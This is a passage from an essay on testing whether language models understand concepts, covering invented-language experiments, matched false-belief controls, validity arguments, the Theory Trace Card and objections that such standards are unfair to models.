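| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
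|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions.

In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside each main verb. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. This goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs tend to be related.

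The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. Models had to combine about 15 such rules. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly. A still harder version replaced letters with numerals and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is identical to the key, the median similarity was 0.65 for Qwen3, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

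Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training datasets for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that the models form abstractions that depend on the meaning of the instructions, but do not claim that this amounts to reasoning or human-like understanding.

That conclusion is well supported, mainly because the experiments were designed so that the obvious shortcuts gave wrong answers. It is also compatible with the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found. A few exact translations are enough to show that a model can use the meaning of a rule, even if a 40% failure rate means it often doesn't use a concept properly. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which followed invented rules in one and misapplied familiar concepts in the other.

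Zimmerman and colleagues also contrast the models' difficulties with their high benchmark scores, such as GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K, and suspect that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity. The contrast is weak evidence, because a translation written in punctuation requires skills that a mathematics test is not supposed to measure, and many good readers would fail it. Their better argument is that a model can produce a plausible answer either from familiar patterns or by grasping the meaning, and many benchmarks do not distinguish between the two.

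### A full argument for one claim

Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the system, the target and the account of understanding before weighing the evidence for a claim. In the claim "this model understands that others can hold false beliefs", the system is one released version of a language model, at one reasoning setting and without tools. The target is the fact that people can believe something untrue because of what they have seen or heard, and will act on that belief. The account requires both ability and an inner model, but no particular history or experience.

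Suppose the model has correctly answered questions about 95 of 100 stories like Maxi's. Under Kane's approach, the tester must then defend every inference from that score to the claim of understanding.

A high score on a set of stories suggests that a model would do well on other stories only if it isn't remembering the ones in the test. To check this, writers can produce new stories after the model's training has ended, with plots that don't follow the classic ones. People should answer questions about both sets, because the new stories might be harder. If the model's score falls from 95% to 70% while people do equally well on both, the model probably relied on memory of the familiar plots, and its original score doesn't show that it would do well on other stories.

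**Matched controls.** The next assumption is that the answers depend on what the character knows. To test this, each story can have four versions. The chocolate starts in either the blue cupboard or the green one, and Maxi either sees it move or doesn't. A model gets credit for a set only if all four answers are right. A model that always named the starting place would answer half of the questions correctly but complete no sets, and one that guessed between the two cupboards would complete one set in 16 on average.

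Other versions should change how Maxi finds out, for example through a phone call, and whether the question contains the word "thinks". People again need to answer these versions, so that a faulty story like the one about Adu's flower doesn't count against the model. The main rival explanation is that the model follows a rule such as "name the place where the object isn't". If the model scored far below people on the true-belief versions, the claim that it tracks beliefs would fail, as it did for OLMo 2.

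A model that understands false beliefs in general should be able to reason about them outside the familiar story of chocolate moved from one cupboard to another. A tester can check this with an equivalent task, which keeps the logic of the story and changes everything else. For example, a meeting is moved from two o'clock to three while Priya is on a plane without internet, and the model is asked when she will expect it to start. Such a task helps test the rival explanation that the model has learned separate habits for familiar kinds of story.

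A harder version of the test, following Zimmerman and colleagues' method, could describe beings who locate objects only by smell. A character who is in the room when the chocolate moves usually knows where it went, but one of these beings with a blocked nose would not, and so would have a false belief. The inference to understanding fails if people given this description get such cases right and the model gets them wrong, even though its answers to control questions show that it followed the description.

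**Inference and action.** The model's predictions about what people will do should also be consistent with its inferences about what they believe, as Muchovej and colleagues required of GPT-4o. For example, the tester says that Maxi wants the chocolate and went to the blue cupboard, and asks the model what he believed. In a new session, the tester supplies the belief the model inferred and asks where Maxi will go. Another check, based on the define-then-apply experiments, is to have the model write a story about a mistaken character and later ask it whether the character was mistaken.

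A model might have learned to answer each kind of question separately. Frequent contradictions between its answers would be evidence of that, but the tester has to allow for random error. Suppose the answer to one yes-or-no question settles the answer to another. If a model answers each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, its answers will contradict each other 18% of the time. Contradictions count against a claim of understanding when they are clearly more common than random error would produce, and more common than in people.

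The tester also has to assume that the model uses what it knows about people's beliefs when nobody asks about them. Suppose the model is an office assistant instructed to prevent mix-ups. It moves a report to a new folder while Ana is offline, and Ana then writes that she is about to send the client the link. The assistant should warn her. In a matched control case, Ana has already replied to a message about the move, so she needs no warning. Without this control, an assistant that warns everybody about everything would pass without considering what Ana knows. If the model regularly predicts, when asked, that Ana will send the wrong link but doesn't warn her, it isn't using what it can infer.

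The last assumption is that the model keeps a record of the character's belief, separate from its record of the facts, and uses it to answer. Researchers could look for internal activity that carries this record in a story where Maxi saw the move, and copy it into the matching story where he didn't. If the assumption is right, the answer about where Maxi will look should change, while the answers about where the chocolate is and what his sister believes should stay the same.

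The model might instead be using a general signal that something is out of date, like the one Sahin and colleagues found for both false beliefs and old photographs. Researchers could test for this by making the same swap in stories about photographs. A shared mechanism would rule out machinery specifically for minds, but not an understanding of false beliefs, since a person might also understand them as one kind of outdated record. The claim of understanding would fail if researchers showed that the answers do not depend on any record of what Maxi believes. Failing to find such a record is weaker evidence, because they may have looked in the wrong place.

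When an inference fails, the tester should make a smaller claim. Each row in this table applies to a model that has passed everything above it.

| What fails | The claim that is left |
|---|---|
| New stories | It gave the right answers to these 100 stories |
| Matched controls | It answers standard false-belief stories correctly, perhaps without tracking beliefs |
| An equivalent task | It tracks false beliefs about where objects are in short stories |
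| Inference and action | It predicts what people with false beliefs will do in a range of settings |
| Interaction | It reasons consistently about false beliefs when asked |
| Internals | It reliably behaves as if it understood false beliefs, by an unknown method |

Someone who defines understanding purely as ability can stop after the evidence from interaction and say that the system "understands". All the evidence must still concern the same system, however. Published results on internals come from Qwen2.5, those on consistency from GPT-4o, and some of the best results on altered stories from Claude, so combining them would not show that any one model understands.

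### Putting the assumptions on a card

Readers can check such an argument only if the tester writes it down. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose a short form for this purpose, the Theory Trace Card, to accompany tests of social abilities. It has four parts:

1. The theory of the ability, and the components it is supposed to have.
2. The components that the test exercises.
3. The task, including the prompt, the form of the answers and the scoring rule.
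4. What the results support, and the limits of that inference.

A completed card for Kosinski's 2024 false-belief test divides theory of mind into tracking beliefs and tracking emotions, a division Kosinski's paper did not state, and notes that the test covers only beliefs. It also notes that the test included true-belief controls and reversed versions, and that a model had to answer every question about a scenario correctly to get credit. The limits it lists include the short, text-only stories and the test's origin in research on Western populations.

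Another card describes an imaginary empathy test in which a model picks a label for a speaker's emotion. The card uses a theory in which empathy also includes sharing feelings, telling one's own feelings from another person's, and regulating emotion. The test covers none of these, so a good score supports only a claim about taking another person's perspective.

Researchers use the card to describe a test, not to judge it, and can complete one for an existing benchmark. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated assumption can still be false, and that a card does not stop people from reading human qualities into a model. They consider it an advantage that two researchers may fill in the same card differently, because this makes the disagreement visible.

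One gap in the form is that it does not require authors to name a rival explanation, and the paper says they need not anticipate every unintended way of passing. Nobody could list them all, but authors could name the most plausible one and the result that would make them withdraw their claim. For the false-belief argument, the rival explanation might be that the model names the place where the object isn't, and the result might be that it fails most true-belief versions that people pass.

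### Is this unfair to models?

After one conversation, and without examining her brain, most people would agree that a neighbour understands that others can be mistaken. Requiring six kinds of evidence before saying the same of a language model can therefore look like a double standard.

One reason is that we know much more about the neighbour before the conversation starts. She grew up among people, as we did, and people who can answer such questions can usually act on the answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 could score in the top 10%. A law graduate with that score probably also has abilities and experience that the exam doesn't test. The same score is weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands the law, because we can't assume it has those other abilities or that experience. The examiner has to rule out other explanations for the score in both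 cases, but what we already know about the graduate rules out most of them.

The objection is sound when testers demand more from models than people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging other systems against an idealised picture of human performance. Adults answered only 83% of the false-belief questions correctly in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' comparison, so a model that gets 85% has not failed. Keller and Eisenmann add that cognitive capacities lie on a continuum and vary among people, so a difference between a model and the average person does not prove that the model lacks a capacity. They also object to critics who treat every failure as decisive and dismiss every success as memorisation. Success on new, well-controlled stories should count as much as failure on them.

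The demand for evidence from a model's internal workings is the hardest to defend, since nobody makes it of people. It is reasonable if the claim is about an internal representation, or if the behaviour leaves a serious rival explanation that only such evidence could rule out. Otherwise, a tester who credits people with understanding because of what they do should be willing to credit a model on the same grounds.

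### Could any model meet the standard?

No finite number of tests can exclude every rival explanation. Each time a model passes a test, a sceptic can suggest that it has another shortcut nobody has thought of, and add a new test.

But a validity argument only has to exclude rival explanations that somebody has a reason to take seriously. For example, if a tester builds stories from 20 details with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible stories, far too many for any model to look up its answers in a stored list. A sceptic would have to propose a more specific explanation, which the tester could then investigate. Testers can also keep the standard from shifting by publishing the tests and pass marks in advance, as Zhu did for the factor analysis of benchmark scores.

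Some models already meet parts of this standard. de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models handled most of the altered stories that GPT-3.5 had failed. Testers can also make simple shortcuts fail while keeping a task solvable, as the invented languages show. A model could in principle pass the remaining tests.

The objection does hold if understanding grief requires having felt it. Nobody can currently show whether an AI system meets that requirement, because there is no accepted way to measure its experience.
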